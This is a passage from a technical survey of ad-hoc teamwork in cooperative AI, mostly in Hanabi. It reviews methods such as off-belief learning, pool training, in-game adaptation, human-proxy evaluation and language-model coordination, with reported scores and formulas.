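The gap is larger for Other-Play, which scored 21.77 points in cross-play but 4.05 with Color Bot. The two kinds of score can also move in opposite directions. Between the second and fourth levels of off-belief learning, Hu and colleagues saw cross-play rise from 23.24 to 23.76 and the score with Color Bot rise from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with Rank Bot fell from 15.99 to 14.46. The agents were getting better at a style of play that their training method reliably produces, and that style suits Color Bot but not Rank Bot.

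In training, SyKLRBR's best response plays with several kinds of partner, but they all belong to one family, and nearly three-quarters of its games are with the top two levels. It probably plays with few partners that prefer colour or rank as strongly as the bots do.

Whether SyKLRBR or off-belief learning is the better ad-hoc player depends on what the builder requires. Off-belief learning has the higher average score across the three bots, 17.4 against 17.1, and its lead is larger with the later Clone Bot figure. SyKLRBR has the higher worst-case score, 16.59 against 14.46. If the bots' scores with their own copies are taken as the best possible, SyKLRBR also has the smaller worst-case regret, about 7 points against almost 10 for off-belief learning with Rank Bot. A builder who cannot predict whether partners will prefer colour or rank hints has some reason to choose SyKLRBR, but off-belief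 learning is the better choice if the builder expects colour hints.

The choice of level 0 also matters. Sriraman and colleagues used a two-level version of SyKLRBR as a baseline, but replaced the random player at the bottom with agents that each follow a fixed convention. In a repeated matching game where some conventions pay more than others, the baseline's agents scored 92% of the best possible score with each other, the highest of the four methods tested, but 42% with unfamiliar partners that stuck to one convention, the lowest. In a second game, where two players have to meet at one of several landmarks, the same baseline reached 94% with such partners, close to the best method. The matching game is another case where the agents that agreed best among themselves did worst with unfamiliar partners, though it does not test Cui and colleagues' original design, which relies on the random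 player to keep conventions out at the start.

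## Training against many partners and adapting during play

The proof that no agent can satisfy incompatible partners matters much less if the agent can work out whom it is playing with. Nekoei and colleagues make this their main reply to the overlap criticism. They accept that, at least in Hanabi, it can be unreasonable to expect one algorithm to play well with every expert the first time they meet, and conclude that agents should learn to adapt quickly. This reply is easy to justify in a repeated lever game but much harder to put into practice in Hanabi.

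### Nine levers, twenty rounds

An agent choosing among nine equal levers has a one-in-nine chance of matching its partner in a single round. In a 20-round version of the game, the partner always pulls the same lever, and the agent sees only whether it earned the point.

The agent tries the levers in random order, crosses off each one that fails, and stays with the first that pays. The partner's lever is equally likely to be in any of the nine places in that order, so the expected number of misses is

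$$\frac{0 + 1 + 2 + \dots + 8}{9} = 4.$$

That leaves an average of 16 successes, compared with 20/9 ≈ 2.2 for an agent that never changes lever. The searching player gets at least 12 with any of the nine possible partners, even though those partners score nothing with each other. If it could also see which lever its partner pulled, it would miss at most once and average 19.1.

If the partner is also searching by the same method, a miss shows only that the two chose different levers in that round, and the partner may next choose the lever the agent has just crossed off. If both keep their lever once they match, and both start a new random order after nine misses, they average about 7.5 misses. If they instead chose completely at random until they matched, they would average about 7.2. Crossing off levers therefore saves three misses with a fixed partner but slightly increases misses with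 a searching one.

Some pairs of searchers do much worse. If both agents work along a row of levers from left to right, returning to the start after the last one, two agents that begin at different levers never choose the same lever at the same time. One of them should keep choosing the same lever while the other searches, but which one does so is another arbitrary choice that strangers cannot settle in advance.

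A single Hanabi game gives an agent less to learn from. A pair can give at most 29 hints in a perfect game, so each player receives about 15. These are divided among ten kinds of hint, whose meaning may also depend on the cards on the table. The agent can't see its own cards, so it often learns what a hint meant only after playing or discarding the card.

Mistakes also do more harm in Hanabi. Suppose the lever players have three lives, so that the third miss ends the game and reduces the score to zero. The agent then succeeds only if the partner's lever is among the first three it tries, and its average falls from 16 to (20 + 19 + 18)/9 ≈ 6.3. This comparison slightly overstates the difficulty of Hanabi, where an agent can learn something safely by watching how its partner responds to hints.

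### A best response to a pool

The usual way to prepare an agent for several conventions is to train a best response to a pool of partners. The agent plays each training game with a randomly drawn partner, without knowing which one it is. An agent with memory can learn to recognise partners from their early moves and adjust. But if a cautious style scores well enough with the whole pool, the agent may learn that instead.

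Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, tried this with two pools of Hanabi agents. One had thirteen agents trained with SAD, the self-play method whose agents had done badly in cross-play, and the other had twelve Other-Play agents. For each pool, they trained a best response to six of the agents and tested it with the rest.

| Pool | Cross-play among its members | Best response with unseen members | The same, with a belief model |
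|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 6.26 | 10.29 | 12.36 |
| Other-Play | 16.88 | 17.49 | 18.30 |

The belief model is a separate network that learns to predict a player's hidden cards from the game so far. It is trained on games by all six training partners, and the best response receives its internal state as an extra input. Muglich and colleagues tested such models on games by unseen agents and found that the models predicted the cards almost as well as one trained on those agents. The best response still scored only about half as much with unseen SAD agents as those agents score with copies of themselves. One likely reason is that the agent must also give hints its partner will understand, and predicting its own cards helps less with that.

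Adding search did not close the gap. Before each move, the agent sampled the hidden cards from the belief model and simulated 200 continuations per legal move, with randomly chosen training partners. This raised the plain best response's score from 10.29 to 12.01, but barely helped the agent that already had the belief model.

Both tests used unseen agents produced by the same method as the training pool, so they show little about other kinds of partners. A belief model trained on SAD agents raised the best response's score with unseen Other-Play agents from 17.49 to 18.11, which is some evidence of wider use, but that best response had already trained with Other-Play agents. A pool can prepare an agent only for conventions that resemble something in it, which is why researchers put so much work into making pools diverse.

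Builders can also train the agent explicitly to represent its partner. *JaxAHT* compares an ordinary learning agent with two that compress the partner's past behaviour into a short internal code. The better of the two scored far higher than the ordinary agent in Overcooked, but both scored markedly lower than the ordinary agent in Mini Hanabi, which has three colours and three ranks. *JaxAHT* suggests that modelling helps where partners need to take different roles, such as fetching onions and delivering dishes. Elsewhere, a network with memory may already infer what it needs, and the extra training goal may interfere with its learning. This explanation is still a hypothesis, and the comparison leaves out full Hanabi because it required too much computation.

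### Choosing among known strategies

An agent may not need to learn a new strategy if it already knows one that suits its partner. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) gave an agent a finite set of known strategies and let it work out during the game which one its partner was using.

There are two unknowns, because what the partner does depends on its strategy and on the agent's own hand, which only the partner can see. Considering every combination of strategy and hand would take too long, so the method uses Gibbs sampling, which alternates between guessing one unknown and guessing the other. Let $u$ be the partner's latest move, $h$ the agent's hand and $\pi$ the partner's strategy. Given everything visible on the table,

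$$P(h \mid \pi, u) \propto P(u \mid h, \pi)\,P(h \mid \pi), \qquad P(\pi \mid h, u) \propto P(u \mid \pi, h)\,P(\pi \mid h).$$

On each of its turns, the agent does the following:

1. It takes its current guess about the partner's strategy as correct and samples a hand, favouring hands that would have led that strategy to make the latest move.
2. It removes any strategy that would almost never have made that move.
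3. It takes the sampled hand as correct and samples a strategy. If strategy L would have made the move with probability 0.6 and strategy R with probability 0.1, and both were equally likely beforehand, it picks L with probability 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86.
4. It adopts the strategy it has sampled most often so far as its new guess, and plays as a copy of that strategy would.

The Hanabi test used seven strategies. Three were learned, two by separate runs of a method called MAPPO and one by Rainbow, and the other four were hand-written programs. Zand and colleagues included the partner's strategy in the agent's set in one experiment and left it out in the other. The last column gives the score of whichever remaining strategy does best with that partner.

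| Partner | With its own copy | Strategy in the set | Left out, first game | Left out, after four games | Best remaining strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO, run 1 | 23.99 | 22.96 | 10.44 | 14.52 | 16.41 |
| MAPPO, run 2 | 23.41 | 21.74 | 11.90 | 14.86 | 15.66 |
| Rainbow | 22.01 | 19.98 | 11.36 | 14.21 | 16.30 |
| Holmesbot | 15.76 | 13.79 | 13.31 | 17.33 | 17.49 |
| Valuebot | 18.50 | 16.10 | 14.28 | 17.24 | 17.44 |
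| IGGI | 16.97 | 16.09 | 10.03 | 11.05 | 13.24 |
| Piers | 17.17 | 16.35 | 9.92 | 11.43 | 12.75 |
| Mean | 19.69 | 18.14 | 11.61 | 14.38 | 15.61 |

When the right strategy is in the set, having to find it during the game lowers the score by only about 1.5 points on average. This is the best evidence that a single Hanabi game can be long enough for an agent to recognise its partner. However, this agent already has a description of every possible partner and only has to pick one.

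Leaving the strategy out cuts the average to 11.61. That is still twice the 5.84 points that the remaining strategies average without adaptation, but four points below the best of them. The agent usually ended up with the most suitable remaining strategy. It did so even in many games that scored zero, presumably after it had already made too many mistakes.

The second experiment is also an easier test than it sounds. Holmesbot and Valuebot play alike, as do IGGI and Piers, and the two MAPPO runs are related. Every partner therefore had at least one tolerable match among the remaining six strategies, with an average score of 12.75 or more. Zand and colleagues acknowledge that the method will do badly if no strategy in the set is compatible with the partner.

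Copying the partner is not always the best response to it, although step 4 assumes it is. In the Holmesbot row, Holmesbot scores 15.76 with its copy but 17.49 with Valuebot. A set of separately trained responses would fix this.

The agent does much better after a few games with the same partner. It keeps adapting until a game scores above zero, then keeps the strategy it held at the end of that game. After four games, it scores on average 1.2 points less than the best remaining strategy.

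Zand and colleagues also trained one best response to all seven strategies. It averaged only 6.03 with the second MAPPO run and 4.28 with Rainbow, although it had trained with both. They did not explore this alternative in detail, so the result is better read as evidence that training with a mixed pool can fail than as a fair test of the approach.

### Retraining with the new partner

If no known strategy fits, the agent has to learn a new one. Nekoei and colleagues measured how long ordinary learning takes when a trained Hanabi agent keeps training with a new, fixed partner. They required each partner to be strong, meaning that it could score highly with some other agent, and measured the diversity of a pool by how far its mean cross-play score falls short of 25. If partners $i$ and $j$ average $C_{ij}$ points together, a pool of $n$ partners has the mean $\overline{C}$ and the diversity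 $D$:

$$\overline{C} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}, \qquad D = \frac{25 - \overline{C}}{25}.$$

$D$ is 0 if every pair scores 25 and 1 if every pair scores nothing. The partners came from off-belief learning and two self-play methods, with and without Other-Play. In independent Q-learning (IQL), each player treats the other as part of the environment. Value-decomposition networks (VDN) instead learn one value for the pair, as a sum of the players' separate values.

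| Diversity | The five partners | Mean cross-play, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | Two IQL agents, VDN, VDN with Other-Play, off-belief level 5 | About 12 |
| 0.62 | IQL, IQL with Other-Play, VDN, VDN with Other-Play, off-belief level 5 | About 10 |
| 0.78 | IQL, IQL with Other-Play, VDN with Other-Play, off-belief levels 1 and 5 | About 6 |

The zero-shot methods did poorly with partners trained differently. The level-5 off-belief agents averaged 24 points with copies of themselves and 19 with a level-1 agent, but between 0 and 9 with all other partners. In two of the pools they scored 0 with the VDN agent trained with Other-Play, even though both methods were designed for play with unfamiliar partners.

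Nekoei and colleagues then took one learner from each of the five methods and trained it further with each partner in turn, using independent Q-learning for all of them. They scored the learners by adaptation regret, which is the total points lost relative to an upper limit, averaged over the five partners.

In the most diverse pool, the IQL and off-belief learners started from the same score. IQL was ahead after 20,000 games, but the off-belief learner was ahead after 200,000. In the other two pools, the off-belief learner was also behind after 20,000 games, but it had started from a much lower score, so this is weaker evidence of slow learning. The off-belief learner finished with the highest average, helped by having an off-belief agent among the partners. Plain IQL and VDN agents both reached higher scores than their Other-Play versions, so training for a good first meeting evidently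 does not make an agent quick to adapt afterwards.

Adaptation regret combines the starting score with the speed of learning, and a very high or low start can dominate the total. Nekoei and colleagues therefore also report scores after set numbers of games. Using each partner's self-play score instead of 25 as the upper limit hardly changes the average regret per game, but it makes the differences in total regret easier to see.

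Running fewer games in parallel, keeping a smaller store of past games and using a slightly higher learning rate all shortened adaptation, up to a point. Even so, no method adapted well to a group of partners without playing thousands of games. A person playing ten games a day would need more than five years to play the IQL learner's first 20,000 games.

These figures measure ordinary retraining, not the limits of adaptation. None of these agents had practised changing partners, whereas Zand and colleagues' agent improved within four games because it only had to choose among strategies it already had.

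### Learning to adapt from the history of play

In-context reinforcement learning aims for similar speed without a fixed list of strategies. A sequence model, the kind of network behind language models, reads the record of recent play and chooses the next action. Its weights stay the same, so any adaptation has to come from that record.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this in OvercookedV2, with 80 learned teammates for training and hand-written ones for testing. Algorithm Distillation trains the model on records of another agent improving from random to expert play with a given teammate, in the hope that the model will learn to improve in the same way. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns to predict an expert's action from a record of play. A third method, AMAGO, trains on the same data but explicitly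 maximises the score.

| Average return | Algorithm Distillation | Decision-Pretrained Transformer | AMAGO | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New teammates, familiar kitchens | 8.1 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 7.4 |
| New teammates, new kitchens | 2.6 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 8.0 |

Each teammate stayed fixed for 100 episodes, but returns did not rise over that time. They still did not rise when the experiments used larger models, longer records or information about the teammate's actions. The result was the same with unseen learned teammates, so the switch to hand-written ones cannot fully explain it.

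The averages still need careful interpretation, because the most capable family of test teammates can complete dishes alone. In four of the six familiar kitchens, it earned 35 to 40 points even with a random partner, which left little for an adaptive agent to add. The failures were clearer in one kitchen with the least capable teammates, where the random agent earned nothing and the two imitation-based methods averaged −18.0 and −23.4. Wrong deliveries lose points, so these agents were lowering the team's score. Jing and colleagues show that three current methods fail to adapt in one game, which is discouraging for Hanabi but doesn't show what a better method could do there.

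### Partners that adapt back

The partners discussed so far all kept a fixed policy. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can reliably cooperate with every partner that also adapts.

The result would be trivial if adaptive partners could punish the first wrong move forever, because a learner could make that move before it had any evidence about its partner. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider only forgiving partners, which they call open-ended. Against such a partner, a learner that commits to one action forever gets the same long-run average payoff whatever happened earlier. The game repeats forever, the learner knows the payoffs, which lie between 0 and 1, and each player has $N \ge 3$ actions.

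Let $V(e, \phi)$ be the long-run average payoff from always taking action $e$ with partner $\phi$, and $V(\mathcal{A}, \phi)$ the average for learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$. The theorem says that there is a game in which, for every algorithm and every $\delta$ between 0 and $(N-2)/N$, some open-ended partner ensures that

$$\max_e V(e, \phi) - V(\mathcal{A}, \phi) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{N-2}{N} - \delta\right]^2.$$

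The proof uses the equal-levers game, repeated forever. With nine levers, the learner can lose about $\frac{1}{2}(7/9)^2 \approx 0.30$ points per round compared with the best fixed lever, however long it plays. The partner can be different for each algorithm, so the theorem does not show that one partner defeats every algorithm.

The first case in the proof is a learner that eventually settles on one lever. With a partner that pulls levers at random, there is some round by which the learner has almost certainly settled. The proof constructs a partner that plays randomly until that round. After that, the partner pulls one special lever whenever the learner pulled it in the previous round, and otherwise keeps playing randomly. If the special lever is the one the learner was least likely to settle on, the learner will usually keep earning 1/9 per round when it could have earned 1.

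A learner that never stops exploring nearly always leaves a lever too early. The partner predicts how long the learner will stay with its current lever, plays randomly for slightly longer than that, and would then match the learner for as long as it stayed. Whether a third kind of learner settles or explores forever depends on chance. One of the two partners still makes it fail, and balancing the two cases produces the square in the bound.

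These partners are designed to exploit a known algorithm, and an agent would rarely meet one by chance. The theorem is about the worst case, so an agent can still score well on average with likely partners. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to Hanabi, which has hidden cards and ends after a limited number of turns.

Loftin and Oliehoek point to several ways around the result. Algorithms with guarantees already exist for "flexible" partners, whose long-run response to an action shows up within a fixed number of rounds. This excludes some ordinary learners, such as a partner that responds to the learner's most frequent past choice. If the learner switches actions after 1,000 rounds, that partner can take another 1,000 rounds to change its response. The general proof may also need a partner that no computer could run, so it remains open whether a computable algorithm could succeed with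 all computable open-ended partners. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt for a sensible reason, as the players in a cognitive hierarchy do.

Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* that an agent can fail with new partners even when those partners are sensible. Loftin et al. assume that each partner does nearly as well as its best fixed action would have done, whoever it plays with, and that any two members of the population cooperate well. The population can still open every game with a secret sequence of moves, and a newcomer that gets the sequence wrong may never recover.

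However, the newcomer can learn from watching members play each other. It imitates them for the first few rounds, until the pair has reached a good pattern of play, and then commits to its side of a suitable pattern. A partner that follows its own interests will keep cooperating or switch to something at least as good for itself. The number of games Loftin and colleagues need for their guarantee grows roughly as $N^{2(\tilde{T}+1)}$, where $N$ is the number of actions and $\tilde{T}$ is the number of rounds of imitation. With two actions, imitating for 3 rounds instead of 20 reduces this factor from $2^{42}$ to $2^8$. With 20 actions, as many as Hanabi has, even one round gives a factor of 160,000, while the test that Bard and colleagues proposed provides only ten sample games.

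## Testing with people and human-like programs

Most of the results so far come from programs playing with programs, and good scores there may not carry over to people. In the Other-Play paper, Hu and colleagues had people play with a self-play agent that averaged 20.99 points with agents from other training seeds. Its games with people averaged 9.15 points.

### Twenty members of a board game club

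The 20 volunteers knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the self-play bot and one with an Other-Play bot, without knowing how either worked. Some shuffles are much harder than others, so two people played each deck, one with each bot. Hu and colleagues also alternated which bot came first, so that practice would not favour either.

| | Other-Play bot | Self-play bot |
|---|---|---|
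| Mean score, points kept, with standard error | 15.75 ± 1.23 | 9.15 ± 1.18 |
| Games bombed out | 45% | 85% |
| Decks with the higher score (two ties) | 15 | 3 |

If the bots were equally good, the Other-Play bot would win at least 15 of the 18 untied decks only 0.4% of the time. The ranking is therefore fairly reliable, but the trial supports few other conclusions because it covers one club, no experts and one bot per method. Players also had only one game with each bot, which is too little to show whether they would have got used to either.

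Both bots' averages are inflated because players kept their points after losing all their lives. If lost games had counted as zero, the self-play bot, which survived three games, would have averaged at most 3 × 25 / 20 = 3.75 points, and the Other-Play bot, which survived eleven, at most 13.75. Hu and colleagues also mention a hand-written program, designed for human partners, that averaged about 15 points with people in 2017, a score that Other-Play roughly matched.

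Cross-play scores ranked the two bots correctly but gave little idea of how much they would differ with people. The Other-Play bot came from a group of twelve agents that averaged 22.07 with each other, about one point more than the self-play bot's 20.99. With people, the difference was 6.6 points. The comparison is rough because the twelve agents also varied in network design. Hu and colleagues consider high cross-play scores necessary for playing well with people at first meeting, but their trial suggests that they are far from sufficient.

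### Building a stand-in for people

Human trials are expensive, and other teams cannot repeat them exactly. Dizdarević and colleagues' Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge replaces the people with human proxies, programs trained on records of human play. The records are 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live. The players all follow the H-Group conventions, a published collection of strategies, but combine them in different ways.

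Dizdarević and colleagues made two proxies for each number of players, in two steps. First, a network with memory learned to predict a person's next move from everything that person had seen, which gave an imitation policy $\pi^{BC}$. Then the network practised with copies of itself to score more points, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation. The second step minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{points}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}\big(\pi^{BC} \,\|\, \pi^{HP}\big),$$

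where $L_{\text{points}}$ is the usual training loss for earning points, $\pi^{HP}$ is the proxy, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the proxy's move probabilities have moved from the imitation's. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.2 or 0.3 for the two-player proxies and 0.1 or 0.15 for the three-player ones.

The second step is necessary because imitation policies fail in positions that the records do not cover. When playing with copies of themselves, the two-player imitations scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player imitations did so in 76% and 66%. All four finished proxies score zero in less than 0.4% of games. They average about 22.8 points in two-player self-play and 21.0 in three-player self-play.

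The penalty is necessary too. In a separate experiment, Dizdarević and colleagues started from an imitation policy that predicted 67% of human moves in unseen games. After practice without the penalty, the agent predicted only 33%, and it played well with copies of itself but badly with the original imitation policy. With $\lambda = 0.13$, it predicted about 61%, and its self-play score rose from 19.53 to 23.42.

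Dizdarević and colleagues offer several pieces of evidence that the finished proxies resemble people:

- They play well with the imitation policies.
- The two-player proxies predict 63% of human moves in unseen games, compared with 66% and 71% before the second step. The human move is among their four likeliest choices 95% of the time.
- They hint about as often as people do, and know about as much about the cards they play.
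- In one game that the researchers examined move by move, 88% of moves followed the H-Group conventions.

The match in hinting and card knowledge is weak evidence, because Canaan and colleagues' evolved agents could agree on both measures and still choose different moves in more than a third of positions. Prediction is a stronger test, but it uses positions that people reached with other people, so it provides little evidence of how someone would respond to an unfamiliar program. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the "ultimate validation" would be games with live players, which they leave for future work.

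The proxies run on the organisers' server. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single evaluation, with 1,000 games for each player count it enters. This stops designers from training with the test partners, while every team still faces the same ones. The organisers also keep most of the human games private. They have released only 1,858 two-player and 1,221 three-player games, to encourage methods that need little human data. In an optional second part of the challenge, agents predict human moves.

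### Which agents do best with the proxies

Bombed-out games count zero here. The agents that used limited human data learned from 1,000 games for each number of players.

| Agent | Human games used | Two players, mean (median) | Three players, mean (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 (22) | – |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 1,000 | 19.41 (20) | 11.89 (12) |
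| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 (16) | 11.55 (6) |
| Other-Play | None | 13.91 (19) | 12.87 (18) |
| Imitation, then practice with a penalty | 1,000 | 12.76 (15) | 14.03 (16) |
| Ordinary self-play | None | 10.16 (14) | 6.34 (0) |
| Imitation alone | 1,000 | 2.12 (0) | 3.31 (0) |
| Best response to an imitation policy | Full dataset | 22.59 (23) | 18.80 (19) |
| The proxies themselves | Full dataset | 22.76 (23) | 20.86 (21) |

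Off-belief learning won the two-player contest without any human data. It has no three-player score because Dizdarević and colleagues had no trained three-player version. Among the other agents trained under the challenge's data limit, imitation followed by practice did best with three players.

Human data is useful when there is enough of it. The best response trained with the full dataset beats off-belief learning by 1.5 points and nearly matches the proxies' own score. Its score of 22.59 is probably somewhat inflated, though, because its training partner learned from the same games as the proxies. Current methods cannot get enough out of only 1,000 games.

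An agent can play well with people without playing like them. The pure imitation agent predicts human moves best among the agents limited to 1,000 games or fewer, but it almost always loses. The best response to an imitation policy predicts human moves very badly but averages over 19 points with two players.

Fictitious co-play trains a best response to many self-play agents and to earlier, weaker versions of them. Here the pool had 36 agents, each saved at four stages of training, which gave 144 partners. The method's low scores are consistent with the earlier finding that training with a pool prepares an agent only for conventions similar to those in the pool, but the scores come from a single training run.

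Scores also depend on which human-like program is the partner. Level-4 off-belief agents average 21 points with these proxies but about 16 with Clone Bot, which imitates players from a different website and had no second training step.

### What people read into hints

Scores do not show what partners understand from each other. In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima and colleagues look for signs of it by comparing expected with actual failures, as described earlier. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the chance that play $i$ fails on the hints and visible cards alone, and $y_i$ is 1 if it did fail and 0 if it did not, the gap over $N$ plays is

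$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i y_i.$$

One example is a card that hints have narrowed down to red or blue and to ranks 2 to 5. The stacks show red 1 and blue 3. After subtracting the cards in view, the card could be any of eight remaining copies, of which three are playable (one red 2 and two blue 4s). The literal chance of failure is therefore 5/8. If people play such cards and fail much less often than that, they have probably learned something from their partner's choices.

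Fukushima and colleagues prove that, over many games, the gap tends to zero if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices convey nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown. They applied the measure to the 425 games between people described earlier, and to 2,040 games in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written programs, called Outer, Intentional and Full. Outer gives hints that add information. Intentional chooses hints to get the person to take particular actions. Full does the same, and treats the person's hints as instructions to play or discard.

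| People's partner | Expected failures | Actual failures | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% | 24.1 |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% | 20.2 |
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% | 6.2 |

(The gaps come from unrounded figures.) All 22 people who played at least three games with both Full and Outer had a larger gap with Full, so the difference between the programs is not just due to which people played with each one.

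Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possible cards across the whole hand than hints from Full and Intentional did. But when a person played a card straight after a hint from Outer, the play failed 31% of the time, compared with about 8% for the other two programs. More grounded information did not help people much when the program chose its hints without predicting how people would respond.

When people played a card that no hint had pointed at, the play failed less often than expected if their partner was human, but more often than expected if it was a program (84.3% of the time, against an expected 72.2%). One explanation is that people took a program's hint about one card as a signal about another, as they might with a human partner, when the hint carried no such signal.

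The games between people also show that players weren't simply choosing the safest-looking card. On the same turns, the card with the lowest literal risk would have failed 15.6% of the time, about three times as often as the card the player chose.

Fukushima and Puphal used the same measure to compare people with off-belief agents. The agents' gap rises from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. The level-5 agent still differs from people mostly in indirect reference, in which a hint about one card prompts the partner to play a different one. After colour hints of this kind, the gap is 61 points for people and 14 for the level-5 agent. Such plays make up only about 4% of human play, which may be why off-belief learning does so well without them when paired with the proxies.

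A larger gap does not mean better play. The level-5 agent averages 24.16 points with its copies, while the human games average 18.52.

### Scoring well and being a good partner

People may dislike a partner they score well with. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students each play two games with a person, two with the rule-based program Piers, and two with a Rainbow agent that had learned by playing with Piers. The students then rated each partner from 1 to 6 on how cooperative it seemed.

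The human partner received an average rating of 4.1, Piers 3.7 and Rainbow 2.4. On a second scale, which measured the feeling of being a team, Piers and the human partner did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The students rated their own contribution about equally with all three partners, so their lower ratings reflected what they thought of the partner.

This comparison between rules and learning is unfair, because an agent trained with a single partner often does badly with others. The students also knew whether their partner was human when they rated it, which may have raised the human partner's ratings. Attig and colleagues do not report game scores and leave the link between ratings and performance to later research.

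According to Fukushima and colleagues' summary of a 2021 experiment by Siu and others, people preferred rule-based agents to learned ones despite similar scores. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) also notes that people still regarded rule-based agents as better teammates after learned agents had begun to score slightly higher.

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight programs in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*. They measured how the programs behaved with each other, then asked people questions, including about preference, trust and predictability. The joint score of a person and a program only weakly predicted whether the person liked the program. Better predictors included how varied the program's actions were and how often it made plainly good or bad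 moves, such as discarding a card when the information available to it showed that the card was playable.

Their evidence also suggests that designers should avoid moves that look irrational to a person, even if they aren't, and a private convention can produce such moves. But eight programs, one of which moves at random, are very few for finding general predictors. For instance, good scores with other kinds of program were among the better predictors, yet the Other-Play agent had the highest such score of the eight. Siu and colleagues had included it as an agent known for poor human ratings.

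### What a proxy can miss

**Adaptation.** A proxy's memory covers earlier moves in the same game, so it can respond to a surprise, but it carries nothing over to the next game. A person may learn after two games what an unfamiliar partner means by a colour hint. Dizdarević and colleagues expect their proxies to adjust to a partner with other conventions, but the human records come from players who all follow the H-Group system, and contain few examples of anyone adjusting to an outsider.

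**Fatigue and patience.** People get tired, lose interest or stop trying after a partner has wasted their hints, while a proxy plays its thousandth game the same way as its first. None of the trials above was long enough to measure this difference. Bard and colleagues also noticed that online players often abandon games that can no longer reach a perfect score. A proxy plays every game to the end, and abandoned games bias the records it learns from.

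The two-player proxies are more reliable than the people they represent, so testing with them might not expose an agent that copes badly with human error. Playing with copies of themselves, they bomb out in about one game in a thousand. The two-player games behind them average 23.1 points, while Fukushima and colleagues' sample of completed games from the same website averages 18.5. The lowest score among the 101,096 games is 1, so the records probably include no bombed-out games, which score zero. In Fukushima and colleagues' sample, counting the points on the table in lost games raises the average by 1.8. A lost game has at most 24 such points, so at least 1.8 / 24, or roughly 7%, of those games must have bombed out.

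Board game club members, students and H-Group players may understand the same hint differently. The proxies represent only H-Group players, and the two proxies for each player count play well together, so the second adds little variety. Training on thousands of people may also blend their styles, while a real partner usually has one style.

### Combining proxies with live trials

Proxies are best at detecting small differences, because games with them are cheap. The standard errors in Hu and colleagues' trial imply that scores varied from game to game with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 5.4 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $\delta$ between two agents at the usual 5% level, a trial needs about

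$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2 (1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

games with each agent. For a difference of 1.6 points, like the one between off-belief learning and the best response trained on 1,000 games, that is roughly 180 games each. If bombed-out games count zero, scores vary more. The standard deviation was 8.5 in the games between people and programs that Fukushima and colleagues analysed, which raises the number to about 440. Both figures assume independent games, so several games with the same person count for less.

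By the same formula, detecting a difference as large as the 6.6 points between Hu and colleagues' two bots takes only about a dozen games per bot. Live trials can therefore be small if they only need to check whether an agent works with people at all, or whether the proxies rank very different agents correctly.

A builder could combine the two as follows:

1. Develop the agent with an imitation policy trained on one group's games, and keep another group's games for testing.
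2. Choose the final version, register the experiment and run the hosted test once.
3. Recruit people from the group that will use the agent. Compare it with at least one agent that did much worse with the proxies, using the same decks for both and alternating the order.
4. Give each person several games in a row with each agent, and report the first game separately from the later ones. The first measures ad-hoc play, and the later ones show whether people adapt.
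5. Record the score under both rules, the bomb-out rate and the convention gap on people's plays. Ask for ratings before revealing what the partner was.

If the live trial reverses the proxies' ranking by more than chance would explain, the builder should trust the results with people and look for the cause in the recorded games. A reversal that appears only after the first game suggests adaptation, while one that appears with beginners but not with experienced players suggests that the proxies represent the wrong group.

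## Language models as unfamiliar partners

The agents discussed so far either learned by playing many games or followed rules written by a programmer. A language model can start playing from a written description of the task, without training on it. The description names things and puts them in an order, which gives strangers something to coordinate on that the players in the lever game lacked. If it mentions a cat before a dog, and says that a light can be on or off, two agents might both conclude that "on" means "cat". The description helps only if both agents interpret it the same way.

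Hayler and colleagues tested this with a new lever game. One lever is worth 1.01 points, slightly more than the rest, and another has a big red arrow on it. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the highest-scoring lever. Both choices are easy to defend, but the two models fail to match because they choose different levers.

### Choosing each move or writing a program

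Hayler and colleagues built two kinds of player. A text agent receives the description, its role and everything it has seen so far, and returns one move. A code agent receives only the description and writes a program that plays both seats. To test two code agents together, the researchers take one seat from each program. The prompts stated that partners would be made independently and asked for policies that score well with them.

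The main test is the Cat and Dog game from the research on off-belief learning. Alice can use a light to signal to Bob which animal is behind a wall, at no loss of points, or give up 5 points to remove the wall. Bob can then guess the animal, gaining 10 points if he is right and losing 10 if he is wrong, or decline to guess.

If Bob reads the light as Alice intends with probability $p$, signalling and guessing earns on average

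$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10.$$

Removing the wall earns 5 for certain, so the light is better only if $p$ exceeds 0.75. Without an agreed code, $p$ is 0.5.

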